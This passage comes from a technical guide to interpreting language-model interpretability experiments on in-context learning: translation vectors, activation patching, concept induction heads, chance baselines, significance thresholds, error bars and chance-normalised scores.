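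Cognates can also distort ablation results. Suppose the intact model gets right the four items that copying solves and five of the other six. If ablating some heads destroys translation but leaves copying intact, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, and the model appears to have kept nearly half its translation ability. Accuracy on the six items that copying can't solve falls from 83% to zero, which correctly shows that the model has lost all of that ability.

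The size of the distortion depends on the language, since French shares many more lookalike words with English than Russian does. A difference between a method's results on French and Russian could therefore reflect the cognates left in each word list.

### Matched tasks

A translation score is more informative alongside tasks that use the same words in other ways. Wendler and colleagues compared three, which they ran in several languages:

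- In the translation task, the model sees four solved translations and then a new word.
- In the repetition task, it has to repeat a word in the same language.
- In the cloze task, it has to fill a gap in a short definition, after two solved examples.

Repetition checks whether the model can produce the output words. If it can't repeat a Chinese word, its failure to translate into Chinese is weak evidence that it can't translate. Repetition is also a natural counterpart to a translation task without cognates, because copying the input is correct only in repetition.

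The cloze task tests whether the model can produce the same word from a description rather than from a single word with the same meaning. One example describes a thing people use to play soccer and basketball, and the answer is "ball". GPT-4 wrote the English sentences and a translation program translated them into the other languages, so errors can occur at either step. Descriptions can also have more than one good answer. A thing that people give as a gift and find in gardens could be a "flower", a "plant" or a "rose". In Estonian, which is rare in Llama 2's training data, the 7-billion-parameter model got 0% on the cloze task. Wendler and colleagues suggest that accepting synonyms or having people write the sentences might raise this score.

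Translation in the reverse direction is another useful comparison, because it uses the same word pairs with input and output swapped. If a vector works from English to French but not from French to English, the two directions must differ in more than which words the model knows.

Translation vectors don't always stop at the word, either. Todd and colleagues added their English-French vector to the ordinary sentence "The word 'x', means" and got the right French word within five tokens 51.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% without the vector. Sometimes GPT-J then carried on writing in French. A check for the right word counts this as a success, but it suggests that the vector also pushes the model toward French in general. (They added the vector again at every generated token, which probably encouraged this.)

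### Mixing both directions

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, combined each task with its reverse. A mixed English-French prompt might look like this:

> dog → chien, maison → house, tree → arbre, lait →

The model has to identify which of two languages the query is in and answer in the other. Each cell gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, first with ten demonstrations and then with the task vector method of Hendel and colleagues, which replaces the demonstrations with one vector.

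| Task | One way | Reverse | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| English-Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| English-Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| Lowercase-uppercase | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |

The task vector does badly on all the mixed tasks, but mixing also hurts the model when it has the demonstrations. In French, accuracy with demonstrations falls from over 0.80 to 0.54. The vector's accuracy is 84–101% of the accuracy with demonstrations in the six one-way translation tests and 65–67% in the three mixed ones. This loss is real but smaller than the drop from 0.84 to 0.35 suggests. The letter task is clearer evidence, because accuracy with demonstrations remains perfect there while the vector gets only 0.55.

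Mixing the two directions may make translation harder for the model itself. Ten mixed demonstrations contain only about five examples of each direction, and some words exist in both languages with different meanings. "Pain" should become "douleur" if it is English and "bread" if it is French. A cognate filter wouldn't necessarily remove such words, since neither translation resembles "pain".

Dong and colleagues explain the vector's failure with a simplified transformer, in which a task is a matrix $W$ that turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $y$. In the simplest case, the model estimates this matrix from $n$ demonstrations by adding up one term for each:

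$$W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single demonstration, blended from the original ones. Its input part is a weighted sum of the demonstration inputs, $x_{tv}$, and its output part is the same weighted sum of the outputs, $y_{tv}$. With only one demonstration, the estimate becomes

$$W' \propto y_{tv}\, x_{tv}^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the same vector, $y_{tv}$. A mixed task needs $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$ for each pair. Both $x$ and $y$ must then be multiples of $y_{tv}$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. This gives $Wy = c^2x$, which has to equal $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore copy a word ($y = x$) or flip its sign ($y = -x$), but it can't translate in both directions.

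Results on two other tasks seem to fit. Task vectors scored 0.98 on copying letters and 0.73 on antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as the sign-flipping case. The antonym comparison is loose, though, because antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar word vectors, not opposite ones.

Taken literally, the argument would also rule out translating a whole dictionary in one direction, since a rank-one matrix would map "dog" and "tree" to multiples of the same output. Yet the vector scored 0.84 from English to French. The individual translations must come from what the real model learned in training, which the simplified model leaves out.

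Function vectors raise a similar problem. Todd and colleagues found that one vector for the next-item task led GPT-J from "Sunday" to "Monday", "December" to "January" and "z" back to "a". A rank-one matrix couldn't follow a cycle of seven distinct weekdays. (They build and insert function vectors differently from task vectors, so this doesn't refute the conjecture directly.)

A simpler explanation is that a vector from mixed demonstrations doesn't clearly specify which language to use. If the model finds the right concept as often as in the one-way tests but picks the language at random, its accuracy should be about half the one-way average. That would be 0.39 for French, 0.38 for Italian and 0.41 for Spanish. The actual scores were 0.35, 0.47 and 0.43. Dong and colleagues also report that on the letter task the vector produces the right letter but mixes up upper and lower case. Both results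 fit this explanation, which doesn't require a rank-one matrix.

They also tried inserting a separate vector at every arrow in prompts that still contained demonstrations. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised average accuracy on the mixed tasks by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points over inserting one vector. The gain is in the predicted direction, but repeated trials had spreads of about one to two points, so it is weak evidence that too few vectors were the main problem.

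### Does Llama translate through English?

About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English and only 0.13% was Chinese. Wendler and colleagues asked whether the model therefore uses English internally when it translates between other languages, such as from French to Chinese. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities with the step the model normally applies to its final layer. This shows which word the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

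In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had much probability in the first 40 layers. The English word was then more probable until about layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten layers. The smaller Llama 2 models showed the same sequence, as did Mistral 7B, which is from another developer.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They are cautious about concluding that the model translates into English first and then into Chinese, because the logit lens captures only the part of the residual stream that bears on the next word. They measured how closely the residual stream lined up with the vectors the model uses to score output words, on a scale where a typical output word's own vector would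 score 100%. The figure stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so much of the internal state must encode something other than an English word.

The translation results come from 353 prompts, but these are not independent, because many of the same Chinese words are the correct answers to the German, French and Russian prompts. The error bars are therefore probably too narrow.

In the repetition task, the model only had to copy a word, but for most languages the probability of English still rose first. For Chinese, the probabilities of English and Chinese rose together. Wendler and colleagues think this might be because all their Chinese words are single tokens. Their own check on Estonian counts against that explanation, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token.

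### Separating concept from language

The logit lens shows what a researcher can read from a layer, but not whether the model uses it. Dumas and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, used activation patching to test this. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts with different concepts and languages, one to translate "book" from German to Italian and the other to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the "book" prompt into the same layer of the "lemon" prompt.

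The prompts differ in both output language and concept, so the answer shows which of these the patch changed. Patching any layer up to 11 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Patching any layer from 12 to 16 changed it to "lemon" in Italian, so the patch had replaced the output language but not the concept. Patching any later layer changed it to "book" in Italian. The model seems to determine the output language first and the concept a few layers later.

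A control with nonsense prompts supports this reading. Dumas and colleagues replaced the book prompt with one that used the same template but paired random words in random languages, so there was no task to infer. Patching from this prompt did not reduce performance up to layer 11, so those layers apparently held only information about the template at that position, such as where the answer should go. When the replacement prompt contained only a label and an opening quotation mark, the part of the template just before the answer, performance started to fall at layer 4.

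The earlier patches never produced "book" in Chinese, the fourth combination. Patching the residual stream at the last token of the word to be translated did produce it, as long as the patch started at layer 15 or earlier and covered every later layer. The lemon prompt still supplied the output language, and the book prompt supplied the concept.

This result has two possible explanations. The model may store one concept that all languages share, or it may store a German version of "book" and know how to turn that into Chinese. To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for a concept across five input languages. If a vector is the sum of a shared concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average over $k$ languages is

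$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

The concept survived averaging across prompts with different language pairs, and the probability of the correct Chinese word rose. If each language had its own version of "book", averaging should have made translation worse. Averaging over five different prompts with the same language pair gave no such improvement, so the gain doesn't come simply from having more prompts.

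One weakness of this test is that the five input languages included Chinese, which was also the output language. One of the averaged vectors therefore came from the Chinese word the model had to produce, so some of the improvement could be copying. The replications on other models used the same five languages. A cleaner version would exclude the output language from the average.

A second experiment makes copying a less likely explanation for the overall result. Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged vectors into a prompt that asked for a definition instead of a translation. They used a separate model to measure how similar the generated definitions were to those in BabelNet. By this measure, the definitions were about as good as or slightly better than those generated from the written word. This held when the output was English and none of the averaged prompts contained English.

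In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the stage with the right concept in the wrong language was less pronounced, which suggests that the computations of language and concept overlap more in these models. The order of the two may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite a study of multilingual factual recall by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order. The words tested here were simple and picturable. Abstract words, or words with no close equivalent in other languages, might behave differently.

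### Separate routes for tokens and concepts

These patching experiments replace the whole residual stream, so they don't identify which components carry the concept. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* looks for individual attention heads that copy a word's meaning rather than its tokens.

Their method relies on words with several tokens. A prompt contains random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The random tokens then appear again, so the model should repeat "waxwing" next. In a corrupted prompt, they replaced everything before the repetition. They patched each head's output from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, just before "w", and measured the change in the probability of "ax", which comes one token later. For a set $C$ of words, the score of head $h$ is

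$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[P(c_2 \mid h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2)\big]$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of the word and both probabilities come from the corrupted prompt. A head that copies one token at a time should affect "w" but not "ax". A head that raises "ax" in advance may be carrying the whole word. They call heads with high scores concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the very next token.

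A head could also get a high concept score by copying several tokens ahead regardless of meaning. The control for this measures the effect on the second token in random sequences. Some heads promoted that token, but their largest effects were at most a third as big as the largest for real words.

The researchers then ablated each group of heads and tested the models on lists of ten words. For translation, each prompt gave ten foreign words followed by their English translations, using the same dictionaries as Todd and colleagues. They excluded pairs with the same first token, which is essential here because a token induction head could otherwise get credit for translating. Each task had 1,024 prompts. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

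| Task | Concept induction heads ablated | Token induction heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The opposite effects in the first two rows are strong evidence because general damage to the model can't easily explain both. The third row also fits, since a model can copy a real word either by its meaning or token by token.

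The concept score uses only multi-token words, so these heads might specialise in long words instead of meaning. With single-token words, ablating these heads still hurt translation more than it hurt copying, but the difference was smaller. Token induction heads may help with meaning when a word is a single token. The two routes are harder to tell apart in suites that keep only single-token items.

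Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved much like Llama 2, while ablating token induction heads had less clear effects in Pythia 6.9B. All the translations were into English, so these ablations test how the model transfers a concept between languages but not what determines the output language.

The later experiments weaken the case that models literally translate through English. Llama 2 can combine a concept from one prompt with a language from another, and the patching results in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* suggest that concept induction heads carry the concept and function-vector heads carry the language. But concepts shared across languages could still be biased toward English, as Wendler and colleagues proposed, and Schut and colleagues argued in 2025 that they are for some tasks.

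## What score counts as chance

A chance level is the score expected from a stated strategy that ignores the relation being tested. It has to be worked out for each task before interpreting the scores, because it varies widely. A model that can't translate should score close to zero on a translation task without cognates, but a model that ignores the rule should still get about a third right on a task where it has to pick one of three words. A single task can also have several chance levels, because there is usually more than one way to ignore the relation.

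Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, tested Qwen3-8B on PrOntoQA, a deduction task about invented categories. A prompt states facts such as "All blints are snicks" and "Hannah is a blint", then asks whether Hannah is a snick. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. In an early version, however, every question with the answer "false" asked about a category that the facts never mentioned. Answering "true" whenever the category appeared in the facts was right 800 times out of 800. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8% on that version, far above guessing but no better than this shortcut, and 73.6% on a later version where the shortcut was removed.

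### Five strategies

In the table, $n$ is the number of items in the dataset.

| Strategy | Expected accuracy | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly among $m$ options | $1/m$ | Multiple choice, picking from a list |
| Always give the most frequent answer, which is correct for $n_{top}$ items | $n_{top}/n$ | Tasks with a few labels, such as sentiment |
| Copy the input, which is correct for $n_{same}$ items | $n_{same}/n$ | Translation, past tenses |
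| Always choose the same position, which is correct for $n_{pos}$ items | $n_{pos}/n$ | Picking a word of a given kind from a list |
| Guess evenly among the $K$ different outputs in the dataset | $1/K$ | Naming a continent, language or sport |

Uniform guessing and the majority baseline are easy to confuse. Suppose 70% of the items have label A, 20% have B and 10% have C. Always answering A is right 70% of the time, while uniform guessing is right a third of the time. Yauney and Mimno (2024) prove in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that the expected accuracy of uniform guessing doesn't depend on how common the labels are, because a uniform guess among $m$ labels matches the correct one with probability $1/m$. A model that picks up the label frequencies from its demonstrations and guesses in proportion to them would have an expected accuracy of $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 =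 0.54$. The majority baseline is the safest of the three here because it is the highest.

Todd and colleagues set chance at one over the list length (1/3 or 1/5) for their list tasks and use the majority baseline for everything else. For a task like picking out the fruit among animals, one over the list length is right only if the fruit appears equally often in every position. If it comes first in 45% of the lists, a model that always picks the first word scores 45%.

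The majority baseline is probably too low for the tasks that involve finding a name in a sentence. It is low because no single name is the answer very often. But if a sentence contains one person and one country, a model that picks one of the two capitalised names at random finds the person half the time.

A chance strategy has to be one that a model could follow without understanding the task. Always choosing the first word doesn't qualify when the task is to give the first word of a list, because that is the relation being tested. Even then, a model that knows only roughly where letters come in the alphabet can beat all five strategies on an ordering task.

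All of these formulas also assume that the model gives a valid answer. If it guesses evenly among the $m$ options but gives a valid answer only a fraction $v$ of the time, its expected accuracy is $v/m$. For example, a model that guesses on two-option questions and gives an invalid answer a third of the time would get 33%, not 50%.

### Open-ended tasks

For an open-ended task, the nominal chance level is close to zero, since a random token from GPT-J's vocabulary would be correct about once in 50,000 tries. A model given no demonstrations can score above that level because it continues the prompt in whatever way its training makes likely, and that continuation is sometimes the right answer.

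Hendel and colleagues measured a baseline by giving models only the query and an arrow, with no examples of the task. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Task | GPT-J | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of a list | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Last letter of a list | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
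| Letter to uppercase | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country to capital | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Antonyms | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

These models date from 2021 to 2023, and newer ones would give different numbers, but the results show how far scores can be from nominal chance. If the lists have three letters, as in the paper's example, guessing gives 0.33 for both list tasks. GPT-J is near that on the first letter, but LLaMA 13B scores 0.77 on the first letter and 0.07 on the last. The 30-billion-parameter version scores 0.96 and 0.02. The LLaMA models apparently tend to repeat the start of the list after an arrow.

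A model's default behaviour affects how much evidence each task provides. With demonstrations, LLaMA 13B scores 1.00 on the first letter and 0.92 on the last. The 0.92 is much better evidence that the model has inferred a rule, because its default behaviour would give almost the opposite result. Similarly, in the letter tasks, LLaMA 13B often continues the alphabet without being asked to, which raises its score on the next letter and lowers it on the previous one.

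An empirical baseline depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a baseline from one paper isn't safe to reuse in another. GPT-J scored 43% on Hendel and colleagues' antonyms after a bare arrow. With Todd and colleagues' "Q:" and "A:" template, it averaged 5.5% over six tasks including antonyms, so its antonym score was at most 33%, even if it scored zero on the other five. The word lists also differ, so the template may not fully explain the gap.

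Leaving out the demonstrations can also make the baseline too low, because demonstrations show the model what kind of output the researcher wants even when they don't reveal the relation. A model that has learned from them that every answer is a continent can guess among six or seven names. With Todd and colleagues' shuffled demonstrations, GPT-J averaged 39.1% on the same six tasks. For open-ended tasks, it therefore makes sense to use the main experiment's template and report at least the score without demonstrations and the score from guessing within the output vocabulary.

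### How far above chance is enough

Suppose a model scores 38% on a task with three options and 100 items. Guessing gives 33.3% on average, but a guesser will often do better or worse than that. The typical size of these deviations is the standard error, which is the 95% margin of error without the factor of 1.96. For a guesser with accuracy $p = 1/3$ on $n = 100$ items, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}}{100}} \approx 0.047$$

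Researchers commonly call a result better than chance if a guesser would do that well at most 5% of the time. With a normal approximation, the threshold is $0.333 + 1.645 \times 0.047 \approx 0.41$. The model's 38% is only about one standard error above chance, so guessing could easily produce it.

The approximation is slightly off because the number of correct answers is a whole number. Under the exact binomial distribution, a guesser gets 41 or more right about 7% of the time and 42 or more about 4% of the time, so the threshold is 42 out of 100.

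Beating the majority baseline, which Todd and colleagues require for their ranking of heads, is a reasonable minimum. But if the test requires no margin above the baseline, a model that only guesses would pass it nearly half the time on a balanced three-option task with 100 items.

### The best of several tries

The threshold of 42 applies to a single run. Researchers often try several templates or sets of demonstrations and report the best score, which gives a model that is only guessing several chances to reach the threshold. If a model guesses on eight independent runs of the three-option task, its expected best score is about $0.333 + 1.42 \times 0.047 \approx 0.40$, where 1.42 is the expected maximum of eight draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of the eight runs reaches 42 about 30% of the time.

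Yauney and Mimno propose comparing the best of $t$ prompts with the best of $t$ random guessers. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ of the $n$ items right, with $F(-1) = 0$. All $t$ guessers get at most $k$ right with probability $F(k)^t$, so the best one gets exactly $k$ right with probability $F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t$. The expected best accuracy is therefore

$$E[\text{acc}_{max}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right]$$

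With $t = 1$, this is $p$, the ordinary baseline. For a two-option task with 100 items, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. With 1,000 items, reaching that average would take more than 10,000 guessers, so the correction matters mainly for small datasets.

They tested six language models of about seven billion parameters on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a public collection of varied language-model tasks. They used one, two or four demonstrations, for a total of 288 combinations of model, task and number of demonstrations. For each combination, they tried up to 200 choices of demonstrations and kept the best. They also limited each task to 200 items and compressed the models to four bits per parameter, which made the tasks harder.

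The best prompt beat the ordinary baseline in 255 of the 288 cases, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the stronger baseline. Five of the 16 tasks, including guessing a film from a string of emoji, account for 51 of the 56 cases, so most tasks were hardly affected.

The problem was also smaller in published results they reanalysed. When other researchers had tried only ten instructions per task on more capable models, 3.3% of the above-chance results on one set of tasks and 6.0% on another fell below the stronger baseline. In a search over 320 templates with 1,000 items per task, the figure was 9.8%. The 22% is best read as what can happen with weak models, small datasets and a long search.

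The stronger baseline is an average, not a significance threshold, and roughly half of all searches by pure guessers would beat it. The probability that the best of $t$ guessers gets at least $k$ right is

$$1 - F(k-1)^t$$

For eight runs of the three-option task, this falls below 5% only at 46 correct answers, well above the expected best of 40.

The formula assumes that the guessers are independent, but eight templates run on one model and the same items will often produce the same answers, right or wrong. The best of the eight is then less likely to score high by luck than the formula implies. If all eight runs are identical, the best score is the score of one run. The baseline can therefore be too strict, and Yauney and Mimno acknowledge that this dependence makes a formal test difficult.

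A cleaner solution is to choose the template on some items and score it on others. The ordinary baseline then applies to the second score, as long as the researcher uses those items only once. This is easy for tasks with thousands of word pairs, but not for a task built on the 26 letters of the alphabet. With either method, readers need to know how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 papers on in-context learning from a 2023 conference. Three reported the best result over several prompts, and only one of those three reported how many times it had used the evaluation data.

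### Testing many tasks at once

Testing a model on many tasks also makes a false success more likely. If a model is guessing on 40 tasks and has a 5% probability of appearing to beat chance on each, it will appear to do so on two of them on average. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one such false success is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tasks. With 40 tasks, the threshold for each one is a score that a guesser would reach at most 0.125% of the time. For three options and 100 items, the normal approximation gives $0.333 + 3.02 \times 0.047 \approx 0.48$, and the exact threshold is 49 out of 100.

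The correction protects against false successes but makes real ones harder to detect. With 100 items, a model with a true accuracy of 45% passes the uncorrected threshold of 42 correct answers about 76% of the time, but passes the corrected threshold of 49 only 24% of the time. Using more items helps with both problems. With 400 items per task, the corrected threshold drops to about 40%, slightly below the uncorrected threshold of 42% for 100 items.

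Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. The claim that the model can do at least one of these 40 tasks needs the correction. If the tests only select tasks for a later analysis, including two that the model can't do may be less harmful than excluding many that it can partly do. Researchers then have to remember that the model may have passed a few of the selected tasks by luck.

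### Error bars on small tasks

The calculations so far started from a known chance level, but an error bar around a model's score is harder to calculate because the model's true accuracy is unknown. The usual 95% interval uses the observed accuracy instead. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this interval on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, not 95%.

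That is a modest error, but the method breaks down completely at the extremes. If a model gets none of 50 items right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the researcher knew the true accuracy was exactly zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$ is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

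If a model answers 0 out of 50 items correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 0 to about 7%. This matters for open-ended tasks, where an observed baseline of 0.00 is common. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely has nearly the same upper limit.

Bowyer and colleagues also advise treating each subtask of a benchmark separately, because items from different subtasks come from different distributions. So forty tasks with 100 items each are not equivalent to one task with 4,000 items.

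Items within one task may not be independent either. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related items. Miller found that they were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages.

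Word-pair suites have similar clusters when the same query appears in several templates or languages. Suppose the 100 items of the three-option task are 20 queries in five templates each, and results for the same query correlate at 0.5. The effective number of items is $100/(1 + 4 \times 0.5) \approx 33$, by the same reasoning as for near-duplicate tasks. The standard error rises from 0.047 to 0.082, and the 5% threshold from 0.41 to 0.47.

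Comparisons between two conditions are easier to make precise, because both usually run on the same items. Suppose an intact model gets 80 of 100 items right and the ablated one gets 70. Treating these as separate samples gives the difference a standard error of 0.061, so a drop of 0.10 is only 1.6 standard errors. Now suppose the ablation lost 12 items that the model used to get right and gained 2 that it used to get wrong. The standard error of the paired difference is

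$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\left[\frac{12+2}{100} - \left(\frac{12-2}{100}\right)^2\right]} \approx 0.036$$

and the same drop is 2.8 standard errors.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging can help on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. For models at about 50% accuracy, a significant difference is about 11 points in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. If each model also answers every question many times and the results are averaged, 2 to 4 points are enough. Researchers using small-task suites usually score the model's most probable token, so repeating an identical prompt gains nothing. Averaging over different sets of demonstrations could help instead, because the choice of demonstrations also adds noise.

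Current practice seems to fall short of this. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. The calculations take little work. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that computes intervals, paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons from a table of item-by-item results.

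### The chance-normalised score

After an ablation, the same accuracy can mean different things on different tasks. A score of 50% means that the ability has gone if there are two options, but that much of it remains if the task is open-ended. Kean and Boix-Adsera put tasks on a common scale with a chance-normalised score:

$$R = \frac{a - c}{a_0 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy after the intervention, $a_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model and $c$ is the chance level. A score of 1 means the intervention left accuracy unchanged, and 0 means it reduced accuracy to chance. The formula matches the faithfulness measure of Rai and colleagues, except that it uses the chance level in place of the fully ablated model's performance.

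A weakness of $R$ is that dividing by $a_0 - c$ turns a tiny change in accuracy into a large change in the score when the intact model is barely above chance. Kean and Boix-Adsera's comparison tasks include PrOntoQA and a pattern-completion task in the style of Raven's matrices, both with a chance level of 0.5. The last column shows how much $R$ changes if the accuracy after the intervention changes by two percentage points.

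| Model and task | Intact accuracy | Range above chance | Change in $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, PrOntoQA | 0.989 | 0.489 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B, PrOntoQA | 0.736 | 0.236 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Raven | 0.692 | 0.192 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B, Raven | 0.540 | 0.040 | 0.50 |

Kean and Boix-Adsera call the Raven results for Qwen uninterpretable, and its accuracy of 0.540 supports that judgment. If the Raven test set had 256 items, like the test sets for their main logic task, the margin of error would be about six points, so the model might not be above chance.

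If the intact model's measured accuracy is below chance, the score can become absurd. For example, if chance is 0.50 and accuracy falls from 0.49 to 0.45 after the intervention, $R = (-0.05)/(-0.01) = 5$, which would mean the damaged model kept 500% of its ability.

A minimum range above chance prevents this. For instance, a researcher could require the intact model to beat chance by at least 0.2, in addition to passing the significance threshold. With enough items, even a very small difference is statistically significant, so the significance test alone doesn't guarantee a usable denominator. (Gemma's 0.692 on the Raven task would just miss this limit, although Kean and Boix-Adsera consider it usable.)

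Negative scores need a separate check. Kean and Boix-Adsera count any response outside the permitted answers as wrong, so an intervention that stops a model from answering "1" or "2" can bring its accuracy to zero. On a two-option task with perfect intact accuracy, $R$ is then $(0 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = -1$. The answer format has broken down, but the researcher can't tell from the score whether the model still has the ability. Reporting the share of valid answers alongside the accuracy makes such cases visible.

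### What an average over tasks hides

A macro-average gives every task the same weight. If the tasks have different chance levels, an average of raw accuracies mixes numbers that aren't comparable. Consider an invented suite in which an ablation takes every task from 90% down to chance:

| Task | Chance | Intact | Ablated | Drop | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two labels | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
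| Picking from five words | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Translation | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0 |

The ablated model still averages 23%, although it has lost all three abilities. The raw drop is more than twice as large for translation as for sentiment only because the translation score had further to fall. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the ablated heads specialise in translation.

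Averaging $R$ avoids that mistake but lets one unstable task dominate. If 17 tasks have a score of 0.9 and the eighteenth has the absurd score of 5 from the earlier example, the average is 1.13, and the ablation appears to have improved the model. A more stable alternative is to add up the numerators and denominators before dividing:

$$R_{pooled} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - c_t)}{\sum_t (a_{0,t} - c_t)}$$

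where $t$ runs over the tasks. Tasks with little room above chance then have little influence. The cost is that open-ended tasks, which have the most room, count for more.

The same formula can show whether Hendel and colleagues' main result depends on their baselines, with $c$ as the score without demonstrations and $a_0$ as the score with them. For LLaMA 13B, the averages over all 18 tasks are 0.15 without demonstrations, 0.79 with the task vector and 0.87 with demonstrations. The task vector keeps 91% of the raw accuracy and 90% of the gain from demonstrations, so their conclusion holds up well on average.

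Subtracting the baseline can make a bigger difference for individual tasks. For French to English, the three scores are 0.25, 0.54 and 0.72, so the task vector keeps 75% of the raw accuracy but only 62% of the gain over the baseline. The baselines average 0.15 but range from 0.00 (changing a letter to uppercase) to 0.77 (picking the first letter of a list), so a table of baselines for each task is much more useful than the average alone.

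## Tasks that test format alone

Researchers use two very different things to control for format. One is a formatting-only task, in which the model changes the written form of a word and nothing else:

> table → Table, house → House, bread → Bread, milk →

The other is an uninformative prompt, which keeps the template and query of the original task but removes the relation between inputs and outputs.

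A formatting-only task and an uninformative prompt help rule out different explanations for a model's score on a task such as antonyms. If the model fails at antonyms but succeeds at capitalisation, which tests only formatting, the template and scoring are unlikely to be the cause. If it succeeds at antonyms, it may have learned only what outputs look like from the demonstrations and guessed the rest. An uninformative prompt tests this, because the score should drop sharply if the model needed the correct pairs. A researcher therefore hopes for a high score on the formatting-only task and a low score with the uninformative prompt.

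### A ladder of uninformative prompts

There are several ways to remove the relation, and they leave different amounts of information in the prompt.

| Prompt | Example | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct demonstrations | big → small, hot → cold, early → late, clean → | The relation and everything below |
| Outputs shuffled within the task | big → late, hot → small, early → cold, clean → | The template, the kind of input and real outputs of the task |
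| Random words as outputs | big → spoon, hot → river, early → pencil, clean → | The template, the kind of input and the length of an answer |
| Inputs only | big, hot, early, clean → | The kind of input |
| No demonstrations | clean → | The query and an arrow |

Comparing performance on two prompts that differ mainly in one piece of information shows roughly how much that information helps the model. For example, the difference in performance between prompts with shuffled outputs and prompts with random words comes mostly from seeing the task's real output vocabulary.

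The scores don't have to fall at every step, though, because random words can mislead a model as well as fail to inform it. After the random answers "spoon", "river" and "pencil", a model may respond to the input "clean" with another unrelated noun, and so do worse than with no demonstrations.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) tested versions of all these prompts on classification and multiple-choice tasks such as sentiment analysis. When the models predicted a label from a text in the usual way, prompts with random English words as labels scored 5 to 16 percentage points lower than prompts with labels assigned at random from the correct set. Prompts with inputs but no labels scored about the same as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source also lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons.

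The models in these tests only had to choose among the permitted labels. In a word-pair suite, the correct token must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, so a model given no demonstrations has much more to infer.

### What shuffled outputs give away

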